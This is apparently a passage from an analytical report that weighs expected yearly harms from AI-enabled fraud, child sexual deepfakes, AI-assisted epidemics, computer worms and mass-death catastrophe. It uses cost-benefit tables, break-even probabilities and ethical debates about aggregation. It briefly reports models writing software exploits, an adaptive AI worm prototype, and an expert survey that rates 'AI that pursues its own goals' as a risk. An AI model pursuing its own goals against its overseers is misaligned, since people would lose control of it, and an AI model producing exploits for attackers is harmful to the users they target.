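The fraud estimate is a rough guess about the present, while the figures for common attacks and worms assume that powerful models are freely available. The estimates are therefore not directly comparable, but small attacks seem to do more expected harm than worms. In some cases the survey totals would make worms more harmful, but those totals start from a level of damage at least ten times what history suggests.

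The limited size of even the largest cyberattacks is another reason to expect more total harm from small ones, and it does not depend on Anterola and colleagues' split. A $100 billion attack would need an AI-attributable probability of 16% a year to match the $16 billion of fraud, and no cyberattack has ever come close to that size. A $10 billion attack could not match it even if AI caused one every year. Halstead and Righetti's upper limit for a worm is $150 billion, less than a third of what cybercrime already costs in a year, so the worst attacks would have to be much larger to dominate expected losses. In biology, by contrast, a single epidemic could do thousands of times as much harm as a year of AI fraud, so even a small probability matters.

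### What changed in 2026

Several developments in 2026 have made large attacks more likely or potentially more damaging. When Halstead and Righetti ran their survey, the median respondents expected AI to give moderately skilled hackers elite exploits around 2030. Anthropic then tested Mythos Preview on flaws in the Firefox browser, and it produced a working exploit 181 times. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. In another test, Mythos Preview wrote exploits for 18 of 21 recently fixed flaws in the core of Windows, the first within 31 minutes of the fix's release. An attacker with that ability could strike long before most users had updated their computers.

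None of the exploits that Anthropic described met all of Halstead and Righetti's conditions for an elite exploit. The closest took full control of a computer without any action by its user, but it worked on FreeBSD, which has too few users to meet the conditions. Halstead and Righetti still find it hard to rule out that a model this capable would meet their condition if people could download it without safeguards. Anthropic at first gave access only to about 150 vetted organizations that defend computer systems. Under Anterola and colleagues' assumptions, keeping the added harm below $1 billion a year would require restrictions that cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them. Some of Halstead and Righetti's respondents worried that a capable attacker could steal a model and remove its safeguards.

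Researchers have also built a kind of worm that the GovAI model leaves out. Older worms follow fixed instructions, so patching the flaw they exploit can stop them. The prototype in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) uses AI to adapt as it spreads and does not depend on a single flaw. The researchers kept it in an isolated virtual environment, as Scientific American reported, and informed the Canadian government before publishing. The prototype shows that such a worm is possible, but not how well it would work against real defences.

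The damage could exceed Halstead and Righetti's upper limit of $150 billion if attackers found a serious weakness in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves that software is genuine. That limit is based on worms that exploit flaws in particular software, which the software's maker can fix. Many companies build the same cryptographic algorithm into their products, so one weakness could expose all of them at once, and replacing an algorithm everywhere usually takes years. If attackers could forge the signatures on software updates, they could distribute malware as a trusted update. A $1 trillion attack with a 5% chance of happening each year would have an expected cost of $50 billion a year, about the same as the $49.65 billion from common attacks.

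## Comparing the totals by plain expected value

If each death counts as $14.2 million, the estimates for fraud, abusive imagery, epidemics and cyberattacks can be compared in one table. All the figures are worldwide except those for deepfakes, which cover 11 countries.

| Expected harm a year | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-attributable fraud | $4 billion | $16 billion | $44 billion |
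| Sexual deepfakes of children | $14 billion | $33 billion | $75 billion |
| Total for these frequent harms | $18 billion | $49 billion | $119 billion |
| AI-assisted epidemics | $1.4 billion | $17 billion | $710 billion |
| AI-enabled computer worms | $1 billion | $3 billion | $10 billion |
| Total for epidemics and worms | $2.4 billion | $20 billion | $720 billion |
| AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity | $180 billion | $3.1 trillion | $18 trillion |

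The fraud figures are the American estimates multiplied by four. The deepfake figures are the earlier range of about 1,000 to 5,300 equivalent deaths a year, converted into dollars. For deepfakes and worms, the central estimate is the geometric mean of the low and high values.

In the last row, the central value matches the forecasts made by superforecasters in 2022 and by AI experts in 2026 who assumed slow progress. The high value comes from the experts' 2022 forecast. The low value comes from the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's later project, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%. These forecasts cover mass death by any route, including epidemics, so adding the last row to the others would count some deaths twice.

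The total for frequent harms is probably too low because it leaves out harassment, discrimination, deepfakes of adults, abuse in most countries, and the distress of fraud victims. The total for catastrophic risk also leaves out some harms, such as attacks on power grids.

At the central values, frequent harms are about two and a half times as large as epidemics and worms combined. Including the forecasts of mass death reverses that result, because their central value is about 60 times the total for frequent harms. Even the sceptics' forecast of 0.12% implies more expected harm than the high estimate for fraud and deepfakes. Which total is larger therefore depends mostly on whether one accepts any of these forecasts, even roughly.

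### The break-even probability

People who distrust the forecasts can instead work out how likely a catastrophe would have to be to match the frequent harms:

break-even probability = yearly frequent harm ÷ (deaths in the catastrophe × value per death)

A million deaths at $14.2 million each come to $14.2 trillion. If frequent harms cost $10 billion a year, the break-even probability is $10 billion ÷ $14.2 trillion, or about 0.07% a year. The next table repeats the calculation for other sizes of catastrophe. Its middle column uses the central total, rounded to $50 billion, and its last column uses a generous upper figure of $500 billion, the estimated cost of all hacking and online fraud with or without AI.

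| Deaths in the catastrophe | Frequent harm of $10 billion | $50 billion | $500 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 35% |
| 1 million | 0.07% | 0.35% | 3.5% |
| 800 million | 1 in 1.1 million | 1 in 230,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 8 billion (extinction) | 1 in 11 million | 1 in 2.3 million | 1 in 230,000 |

For epidemics, the result is close. The biosecurity experts forecast that AI as good as the best virologists would add 1.2 percentage points to the yearly risk. With that increase, an average epidemic would have to kill about 290,000 people for the expected harm to reach $50 billion. The forecast covers any epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people, so the true average could easily be above or below 290,000.

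The median superforecaster in 2022 gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, or about 1 in 20,000 a year. That is more than 100 times the break-even probability if frequent harm totals $50 billion, and more than ten times if it totals $500 billion. Critics who call such scenarios imaginary may be right, but for frequent harm to be greater in expectation, the probability of extinction would have to be far below the superforecasters' estimate, and the superforecasters were much less worried than the experts.

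### The inputs that decide the result

The high estimate for frequent harms is about seven times the low one, compared with about 500 times for epidemics and 100 times for mass death. A better survey of scam victims would therefore do little to settle the comparison. Doubling the estimate for frequent harms to allow for everything missing from the table would put it further ahead of the central estimate for epidemics and worms, but it would still be only about a thirtieth of the central estimate for mass death.

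The value of a statistical life also matters, because most fraud losses are already in dollars while the harm from epidemics has to be converted. Under the official figure, one death is as bad as losing $14.2 million. At that rate, 800 million deaths are equivalent to a loss of more than $11,000 trillion, roughly a hundred times what the world produces in a year. Nobody could pay that much, but the sum is only a way to compare harms. An analyst who finds it absurd can convert the dollar losses into deaths instead, and the ratio between the two sides stays the same.

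The $14.2 million is also an American figure. Kip Viscusi and Clayton Masterman concluded in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (2017) that the value people place on small reductions in risk rises roughly in proportion to their income. The United States has about 4% of the world's people and a quarter of its output, so its average income is about six times the world's. Scaling the figure by income would value the average death worldwide at about $2.4 million.

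The fraud estimate would stay at $16 billion. The deepfake estimate would fall from $33 billion to about $5.5 billion because it is based on lost health. The epidemic estimate would fall from $17 billion to about $3 billion. For a catastrophe with a million deaths, the break-even probability would rise from 0.35% to about 0.9%. The central estimate for mass death would fall to $520 billion, still more than 20 times the frequent harms combined.

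Pricing lives by income makes the same safety measure easier to justify in Norway than in Nigeria. In the 1990s, several governments protested when economists writing for the UN's climate panel priced deaths in poor countries at a small fraction of deaths in rich ones. Giving every life the same price avoids this problem and seems the better choice for a harm that crosses borders. That price could be lower than the American one, though. At $2.4 million per life, stolen money would count for six times as many deaths as it does in the tables.

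### A survey that put both kinds of harm on one scale

The totals above come from different researchers using different methods. By contrast, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 AI risks on a single scale. The risks range from discrimination and fraud to weapons and AI that pursues its own goals.

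They used the *Delphi method*, in which people answer anonymously, see everyone's answers and reasons, and then may revise their own. 214 people completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was by 2030. They did this once for "business as usual" and once assuming that companies and governments take cost-effective measures against the risk. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 to 163 per risk.

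Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. These are the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competition between AI developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
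| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

Fraud and discrimination rank below these five. The fraud category also covers blackmail, plagiarism and humiliating or sexual imagery. Even with cost-effective measures in place, the experts gave every risk on the list at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. They estimated that the same measures would cut the chance for weapons and cyberattacks from 21% to 12%.

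The survey's definition of a catastrophe helps explain why fraud has a 5% chance of becoming one. A risk reaches the top level, catastrophe, if it causes more than a million deaths, financial losses of $100 billion or more, or comparable damage to things like democracy or privacy. If a risk could cause several types of harm, the experts had to use the highest level that applied, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the survey. At $14.2 million per death, a million deaths are 142 times as bad as a loss of $100 billion, but both get the same score as human extinction.

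This makes the probabilities very hard to convert into expected harm, and the same answer from one expert can imply more harm than the frequent harms or less. A 21% chance over five years is about 4.6% a year. If the catastrophe is a million deaths, the expected harm is about $650 billion a year, 13 times the frequent harms. If it is a $100 billion loss, the expected harm is $4.6 billion a year, less than a tenth of the frequent harms.

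The survey also didn't specify whether the $100 billion had to come from one event. Some panellists added up losses over the five years. One wrote that AI scams already exceed "the catastrophic threshold of $20b per year", which is $100 billion divided by five. Counted that way, the central estimate of $16 billion a year for AI-attributable fraud would come to $80 billion by 2030, and the high estimate would pass $100 billion in less than three years, without any single theft needing to be larger than the one at Arup. Another panellist pointed out that a million software engineers losing a year's pay of $100,000 would also count as a catastrophe, even if society as a whole was flourishing.

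Experts who rated discrimination disagreed in a similar way. One gave a 70% chance to "substantial" harm, a 30% chance to "severe" harm and none to catastrophe. Another doubted that cost-effective measures could keep the cost of discrimination below $20 billion a year. The experts may have disagreed partly because they read the scale differently, and the averages combine both readings.

Saeri and colleagues raised the money limit from $10 billion after a pilot with six experts, because estimates of current yearly harm already exceeded that sum. Their cited source is the $500 billion estimate for cybercrime by Lukosiute and colleagues, which also exceeds the new limit, although most of that crime would happen without AI. "Severe" losses still stop at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion now belongs to no level.

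A separate problem with the average severity is that it doesn't rank risks by expected harm. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that it is the average of the level numbers, weighted by their probabilities. But each level covers losses about a hundred times as large as the one below, or more. If one risk is certain to cause level 3 harm, a loss of $1 million to $100 million, and another has an even chance of level 1 or level 5, both have an average severity of 3. Yet the expected loss from the second is at least $50 billion, 500 times the most that the first could cause.

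The probabilities may also be too high. People who study a risk tend to worry about it more than others do, and here specialists estimated the risks in their own fields. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that forecasting tournaments gave chances of only 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, though the tournaments defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths. The 24 categories also overlap, and MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining the probabilities into one figure. Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* reports that Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, described the results as a list of things worth attention now.

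The survey is useful as a list of that kind, but it can't supply the probabilities the comparison needs. A repeat survey could supply them by asking about deaths and money separately, and whether the harm would come from one event or build up over the period.

### Counting people who are not yet born

Every estimate so far counts only people alive when the harm occurs. Some philosophers think the loss of all later generations would be far worse than the 8 billion deaths.

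Nick Bostrom gave a well-known version of the argument in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). If the Earth can support a billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lives for about 100 years, the future holds 10¹⁶ (ten thousand trillion) lives. Bostrom considers this number cautious because it assumes that humanity never leaves the planet. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. The $50 billion of frequent harm is equivalent to about 3,500 deaths a year, so counting these future lives would lower the break-even probability for extinction to roughly 1 in 3 trillion.

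Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill apply the same reasoning to spending in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They suppose that $1 billion spent well on AI safety would lower the risk of an existential catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points. Even if the future holds only 10¹⁴ lives, the smallest of their estimates, each dollar would save one life on average. Malaria nets, among the best ways to help people now, save about one life for every $4,000. Greaves and MacAskill conclude that our best options matter more for their effects on the far future than for their effects on the present.

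The argument assumes that a life far in the future counts as much as one today, and that it is bad if happy people never come to exist. Many people reject the second assumption. The philosopher Jan Narveson argued in the 1970s that morality is about making people happy, not about creating more people who would be happy. On that view, extinction is terrible for those who die, but nobody is wronged by never being born, so the loss is 8 billion lives, as in the table.

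David Thorstad accepts both assumptions for the sake of argument and disputes the arithmetic. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he starts with a simple model in which humanity faces the same risk of extinction, *r*, in every century, and each century that it survives has the value *v*. Getting through the present century is then worth *v*/*r* in expectation, counting this century and all later ones. If a policy removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk, it raises the chance of survival by *f* × *r*, so

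value of the policy = (*f* × *r*) × (*v* / *r*) = *f* × *v*

If the risk stays the same every century, removing all of this century's risk would be worth only one century of human life, whatever the level of risk. A higher risk gives a policy more to remove, but it also makes another danger likely to end the future sooner. Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6. If it stayed that high, humanity could expect to survive about five more centuries. At 10 billion lives per century, extinction would prevent about 50 billion future lives instead of ten thousand trillion. The break-even probability for $50 billion of frequent harm would then be about 1 in 17 million, only seven times lower than when only present lives are counted.

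Ord believes that humanity has gained the power to destroy itself before gaining the wisdom to avoid doing so, and that the risk will fall if humanity survives this period. Thorstad replies that for humanity to survive a billion years on average, the risk would have to fall to about 1 in 10 million per century and stay there, which he finds little reason to expect. In *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, he adds that the largest estimates assume people will keep filling all the space available, although birth rates are falling in most of the world.

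Thorstad's model is too simple to be a forecast. Even a small chance that the risk falls to almost nothing would restore much of the enormous expected value. If there is a 1% chance that humanity has a future of 10¹⁶ lives, the expected number is still 10¹⁴. Still, his objections show how much the argument depends on that small chance.

### Tiny probabilities of vast stakes

Many people distrust arguments in which a tiny probability outweighs everything else because the stakes are enormous. Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) illustrates the problem. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a huge reward. Pascal thinks the man is almost certainly lying. But however unlikely Pascal thinks the promise is, the mugger can offer a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet. Philosophers call a theory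 that recommends such bets *fanatical*.

It is hard to reject them without accepting something else that seems wrong, as Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas explain in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. Suppose someone is certain to receive a good thing, and we offer to multiply its value by a million in return for lowering the chance of getting it by a thousandth of its current level. That trade looks excellent each time we offer it, but after 10,000 trades the person has only a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting anything. To avoid that result, one has to refuse some trade, however large the prize, or deny that a series of improvements leaves a person better off.

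A simpler solution is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. The French naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000 in the eighteenth century, because that was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, and such men don't worry about it. But whether a risk falls below the threshold depends on the period over which it is measured. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 1 in 260, which is above Buffon's threshold, but that is only about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is below it.

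Neither figure is tiny by the standards of public safety. The value of a statistical life is itself estimated from risks as small as 1 in 100,000. But a safety rule that protects millions of people from such a risk will almost certainly save some of them, whereas a measure against extinction will most likely make no difference. The worry about tiny probabilities is also stronger for one assessor's work. If a test of a new model lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in a billion, it saves eight of the 8 billion people alive today in expectation, worth about $114 million. Including 10¹⁶ future lives raises the expected number saved to 10 million, which makes almost any other use of the assessor's time look trivial and makes the argument resemble the mugger's.

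### Whether present lives are enough

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments have good reason to spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even if they leave future generations out of the calculation. They use the ordinary cost-benefit analysis that American agencies apply to road safety or pollution. They judge that a set of measures against engineered pandemics, nuclear war and dangerous AI, costing less than $400 billion over ten years, would lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that time by at least 0.1 percentage points.

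If the catastrophe would kill everyone, reducing its probability by 0.1 percentage points would save an expected 340,000 of the 340 million Americans now alive. At $14.2 million each, those lives are worth $4.8 trillion, about 12 times the cost. The calculation excludes people in other countries and anyone born later.

Shulman and Thornley also think this is the better argument to make in a democracy. Voters accept that their government should protect them at a reasonable price, but most would not accept large sacrifices for people who may live in a million years. Concern for future generations would still justify some extra spending, for example on refuges where a few people could survive a disaster. Refuges do little for most people alive today, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis undervalues them.

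The weak point is the assumed risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points, which is a judgement about both the size of the danger and how well the measures would work. Someone who puts the total risk for the decade at 0.01% would have to reject it, because no policy can remove more risk than exists. But the measures' benefits would still cover their cost if they lowered the risk by a little over 0.008 percentage points, a twelfth of what Shulman and Thornley assume.

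## Giving extra weight to severity

Plain expected value makes two assumptions that many people reject. It counts a million deaths in one disaster as exactly as bad as a million separate deaths, and it allows enough small losses to outweigh a death. Giving severe harms extra weight can correct either assumption. But "severe" can mean that an event hurts many people at once or that it hurts each victim badly, and the choice of meaning can change which harms get the extra weight.

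Suppose a computer worm costs 200 million people $50 each in a single day, while 500 people who lost their savings to scammers take their own lives over a year. The worm does $10 billion of harm, and the suicides, at $14.2 million per death, amount to $7.1 billion. Giving extra weight to large events widens this gap, but giving extra weight to badly hurt victims can reverse the ranking, because nobody lost more than $50 to the worm.

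### Many deaths at once

Safety engineers have long faced this problem, because an accident at a chemical plant can kill one worker or a whole neighbourhood. They draw an *FN curve*, which shows how frequently (F) they expect accidents that kill at least a given number of people (N). Regulators can draw a limit line on the same graph and ask that a plant's curve stay below it. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, part of an online engineering textbook, gives the general form of the line:

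yearly chance of an accident with at least *n* deaths ≤ *C* / *n*^α

*C* sets the height of the line, and α sets its steepness. If α is 1, accidents with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer, which engineers call risk-neutral. The Dutch use an α of 2 for industrial plants, so accidents with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times rarer.

Gedeputeerde staten van Zuid-Holland's *Beleidsregel groepsrisicoverantwoording* (2023), a policy rule for permits in the province of South Holland, lists the resulting values: 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents that kill 10 or more people, 1 in 10 million for 100 or more, and 1 in a billion for 1,000 or more. A plant can exceed these values, but the province must then decide whether the risk is acceptable. NIPV's *Impact van de omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* explains that national law now relies mainly on zones around a plant where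 fire, explosion or toxic gas could harm people. South Holland kept the curve because it is densely populated and has a lot of industry.

The Dutch line applies to single plants, and extending it to global catastrophes gives absurd results. At a million deaths it would allow a yearly chance of 1 in a quadrillion (10¹⁵), which no country could achieve even for natural epidemics. A gentler method is to raise the number of deaths in each event to a power slightly above 1:

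weighted harm = probability × deaths^power

Raising each event's death toll to the power of 1.2 makes one event that kills a million people count as 15.8 million deaths, about 16 times as much as a million deaths in separate events.

| Deaths in one event | Weight per death, power of 1.2 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 10 |
| 1 million | 16 |
| 800 million | 60 |
| 8 billion | 96 |

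Small scams, thefts of life savings and sexual deepfakes mostly hurt people one at a time, so the weighting leaves their totals unchanged. Applied to every event, the formula would shrink any harm smaller than one death, but the argument for it is about disasters, so it makes sense to apply it only to larger events. The working estimate for AI-assisted epidemics was 1,200 expected deaths a year, valued at $17 billion. If each epidemic kills 100,000 people, the weighted figure is $170 billion. If epidemics are rarer and kill 1.2 million people each, it is $280 billion, even though the expected deaths are the same.

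Even a power of about 1.09 would be enough for epidemics to match the $49 billion of fraud and deepfakes. No study could measure the right power that precisely, and other formulas give other answers. A Dutch advisory committee on flood defences proposed adding three times the standard deviation, which measures how much the toll varies from year to year, to the expected deaths. A 0.12% yearly chance of a million deaths then scores about 105,000, while 1,200 separate deaths score about 1,300. The first score is about 80 times the second, compared with 16 times under the power of 1.2.

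The analyst also has to decide what counts as one event. The flood of Grok images in January 2026 came from one chatbot over nine days, but thousands of users requested them. If about 160,000 women each lost as much health as in the low estimate for deepfake victims, the harm was equivalent to roughly 150 deaths. The extra weight for severity would multiply that figure by 2.7 if the whole episode counted as one event, but would leave it unchanged if each request counted separately.

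### Whether large events deserve more weight

The best reason for such weights is that a large disaster does damage that the death toll leaves out. A hospital that can treat a thousand patients over a year may fail if they all arrive in one week. If enough nurses, engineers and drivers die or stay at home, supplies of food, water and electricity may fail too. South Holland similarly says that it uses its reference values to prevent "maatschappelijke ontwrichting", or social disruption. But some of this damage consists of further deaths, and an analyst who adds those to the toll and then raises the total to a power may count them twice.

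Giving extra weight to large events can also mean saving fewer people. If each event's death toll is raised to the power of 1.2, preventing one accident that kills 1,000 people takes priority over saving 3,900 people who would die separately. That choice results in 2,900 more deaths, and the families of the people who died separately could fairly object that their relatives counted for less.

Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff argued in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984) that no function of the number of deaths adequately models how accidents affect society. One reason is that people treat accidents as signals of future trouble. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant caused no known deaths, but it led to much stricter regulation and turned many Americans against nuclear power. The first AI-assisted biological attack might have a similar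 effect even if it killed only ten people, because it would show other attackers that the method works. Raising the number of deaths to the power of 1.2 would increase the attack's weight by less than 60%. Describing the likely consequences in detail, as Slovic and colleagues recommended, takes more work but lets readers see why the attack gets extra weight.

Limit lines can also lead to unreasonable and inconsistent decisions, as Evans and Verlander (1997) argue in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*. A regulator who uses a line looks only at the point where the curve comes closest to it or exceeds it most. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, give an example of the inconsistency. On average, one system has an accident with 10 deaths every ten years, and another has an accident with 100 deaths every hundred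 years. Each exactly meets a limit of 1/*n*. Treated as one system with twice the limit, they reach only 55% of it.

If both kinds of accident became one and a half times as frequent, each system would fail when judged alone, but the two would pass when judged together. Evans and Verlander recommend minimizing average harm instead. Their objection applies to the Dutch line but not to the power of 1.2, because average harm can still include a power weight. A per-event trigger has a similar flaw, because two attacks that each cost $600 million would both fall below California's billion-dollar threshold.

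### Badly hurt victims

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon uses a well-known example to argue against adding up small harms. Jones has had an accident in a television station's transmitter room during a World Cup match. Fallen equipment has crushed his hand and is giving him extremely painful shocks. Freeing him would interrupt the broadcast for fifteen minutes, and the match has an hour left. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching. In *Philosophers and the World Cup*, Bertram (2006) doubted that most people share this view.

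Scanlon's answer follows from his theory, *contractualism*, which holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains, people may object to a principle only on their own behalf. Each viewer can complain about missing fifteen minutes of football, but the viewers cannot combine their complaints, and Jones's complaint is stronger than any one of theirs. By the same reasoning, no number of people who each lost $50 to a scam could outweigh one person killed in an AI-assisted attack.

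The theory also allows complaints about more than lost welfare. People can object to a rule that assigns burdens by race even if a lottery would impose the same burdens. So if biased software rejects an applicant because of her race, she has a stronger complaint than someone who loses a similar job by chance, even if both lose the same pay.

Refusing ever to add up harms across people is hard to accept when the harms are nearly equal. In a case based on Derek Parfit's work, either one person suffers agony for 100 years or a million people each suffer it for 100 years minus a day. The single person has the strongest complaint, but few would spare that person and let the million suffer.

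In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) argues that enough headaches can outweigh a death. He reasons in small steps. Some number of severe mutilations is worse than one death. Some larger number of slightly lesser injuries is worse than those mutilations, and so on down through broken ankles and mild sprains to headaches. If every step is correct, and if "worse than" carries over from one step to the next, some number of headaches is worse than a death. One could take similar steps from a death to lost life savings, then to a lost month's pay and a $500 scam. Under plain expected value, enough small losses do outweigh a death, and 28,400 losses of $500 are as bad as one death.

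Norcross adds that most people already accept such trades. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would probably save many American lives each year, and its main drawback would be inconvenience, yet hardly anyone thinks the government is obliged to impose one.

*Parfit on aggregation and iteration* (2012) presents another argument for adding. Suppose we can give one person an extra year of life or give a million people an extra minute each. The year seems more important. But if we face this choice a million times, once for each person, always choosing the minutes gives everyone a million minutes, or 1.9 years, instead of one year. Scam messages also do repeated harm. Deleting them for a minute a day is trivial, but over 60 years it takes each person 365 hours, which even Scanlon could treat as a single complaint.

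People may also favor Jones because he is so much worse off than the viewers. Parfit separates how badly off someone is from how much they stand to lose. Suppose a woman called Blue faces 100 days of pain and many other people face 10 days each. Many of us would spare Blue her 100 days before sparing any number of the others their 10. Now suppose everyone faces 100 days, and we can spare Blue all of hers or spare everyone, including Blue, 10 days. Sparing everyone 10 days seems clearly better, even though Blue's possible gain is still 100 days. Parfit concludes that people have stronger claims the worse off they are, a view called *prioritarianism*. On this view, someone who loses $5,000 out of $6,000 in savings has a stronger claim than someone who loses $5,000 out of $600,000, although the fraud totals count both losses equally.

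### When small claims count

Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, takes a middle position. He argues that we should save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden before saving one person from death, but should save that one person before sparing any number of people a very minor harm. Patrick Tomlin's *On Limited Aggregation* sets out the rule. Everyone who stands to lose something has a claim to help, and the claim is stronger the more they would gain from help and the worse off they would be without it. We should satisfy the greatest sum of claims, counting only those that are strong enough relative to the strongest claim competing with them.

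Voorhoeve's *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize* (2017) proposes that a claim should count only if we could sympathize with the person's wish to put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. We might sympathize with someone who would let a stranger die to avoid being bedridden for life, but not with someone who would do so to avoid losing $500.

Small scams therefore do not count when weighed against preventing deaths. Losing one's life savings might count if it ruined the victim permanently. The central estimate for sexual deepfakes comes to about $27,500 per child, or 1/500 of a death, so by that measure most of these claims would not count either. But lasting trauma could give some victims much stronger claims, and the measure also leaves out the wrong done to them. All the deaths in a catastrophe count, and a million of them outweigh one because the claims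 are equally strong.

The rule gives no fixed ranking, because a claim that is too weak to compete with a death may be strong enough to compete with a theft. Tomlin argues that this makes the view inconsistent. Suppose an assessor can run either a test that would save 10,000 people from losing a month's pay or one that would save 100 people from losing their life savings. If a month's pay is large enough to count against life savings, the rule favors the first test. Now suppose each test would also save one person's life. If life savings count against a death but a month's pay does not, the rule favors the second test, although both tests gained the same benefit. Kirsten Mann's *The relevance view* defends Voorhoeve's approach against this criticism. Assessors choosing between packages of tests would run into this problem often, since one package can cover several harms.

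### Judging a risk by its chance or its outcome

Nobody knows in advance whom an epidemic would kill. If 1,200 expected deaths a year are spread over 8 billion people, each person has about a 1 in 7 million chance of dying each year, worth about $2 at $14.2 million per death. If we compare people's claims individually instead of adding them up, the epidemic's rank depends on whether we assess the claims before or after we know who dies. If claims depend on the chance of harm, each person's is worth about $2, far weaker than that of someone who has just lost $500 to a scam, so the epidemic can rank at the bottom. If they depend on the outcome, those who would die have the strongest claims of all, so it can rank at the top.

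Both approaches face objections. Judging only by outcomes seems to forbid driving, because someone will die in an accident and has a stronger complaint than anyone who would have to take the bus. Most contractualists, including Scanlon, now give some weight to people's chances beforehand. But judging only by chances can excuse a harm that is certain to happen to someone. In a case by the philosopher Sophia Reibetanz, 100 workers are in a field with an unexploded mine that will seriously injure one of them. Another person can disarm it but will catch pneumonia, which is a tenth as bad as the injury. If we judge only by chances, each worker's 1% risk of injury is a weaker complaint than certain pneumonia, so the other person may refuse, even though one worker will then suffer ten times as much.

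In *Great harms from small benefits grow*, Norcross (1998) argues that enough headaches can outweigh a death. He thinks most people would accept that one death is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since about five of them would die. He thinks they would also accept that those risks are better than a day-long headache for each of the five million, because people run such risks for small conveniences. It follows that the headaches are worse than one death. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject one of the two comparisons or deny that they can be combined.

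Fraud is also only a risk until it happens. The estimated $4 billion a year of AI-attributable fraud in the United States comes to about $15 per adult. When claims are discounted by the chance of harm, those against fraud and those against epidemics are both small and roughly similar in strength. Even Voorhoeve's rule would let such claims add up, giving a result close to plain expected value. The ranking becomes misleading when an assessor counts scam victims' losses after the theft but epidemic victims' expected losses before the attack, and so compares $500 with $2.

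Unlike the mine, an epidemic will probably kill nobody this year. One way to judge it by outcomes is to weight everyone's claims in each possible outcome by that outcome's probability. An unlikely epidemic then counts for less than a certain one, but its victims' claims are still claims to be saved from death.

### The harms ranked again

Each victim's loss, measured as a fraction of a death, can also be raised to the power of 1.2. A death then keeps its full value, a $145,000 loss of life savings keeps 40%, an average deepfake 29% and a $500 scam 13%. Small harms still add up, as Norcross thinks they should, but each counts for less. The table applies this weight to outcomes and compares it with the weight for large events. Half the scams in Gallup's survey cost $500 or less, and together they account for at most 4.5% of the money lost, so the table lists them separately.

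| Expected harm a year, central estimates | Unweighted | Extra weight for large events | Extra weight for badly hurt victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity | $3.1 trillion | $190 trillion | $3.1 trillion |
| Sexual deepfakes of children | $33 billion | $33 billion | $9 billion |
| AI-assisted epidemics | $17 billion | $170–280 billion | $17 billion |
| Scams that cost more than $500 | $15 billion | $15 billion | $4 billion |
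| Computer worms | $3 billion | $11 billion | under $1 billion |
| Scams that cost $500 or less | under $1 billion | under $1 billion | under $0.1 billion |

The last column uses the average loss per victim in each row, so it understates the harm to people who lose their life savings. The worm row is based on the assumption that each attack costs $10 billion and that many people each lose a small amount.

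Epidemics move from third place to second under both weights. When large events get extra weight, epidemics count at least ten times as much. When badly hurt victims get extra weight, the figure for epidemics stays the same, while the combined figure for fraud and deepfakes falls from about $49 billion to $13 billion. In every column, mass death ranks first, small scams rank last, and deepfakes rank above the larger scams.

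Worms keep their rank, but the two weights change their expected harm in opposite directions. In the high estimate, worms' expected harm is $10 billion a year. If each worm cost $150 billion, the weight for large events would raise that to about $64 billion, above fraud and deepfakes. Voorhoeve's rule would remove nearly all of this harm from a comparison with deaths, except where an attack killed people, for example by shutting down hospitals.

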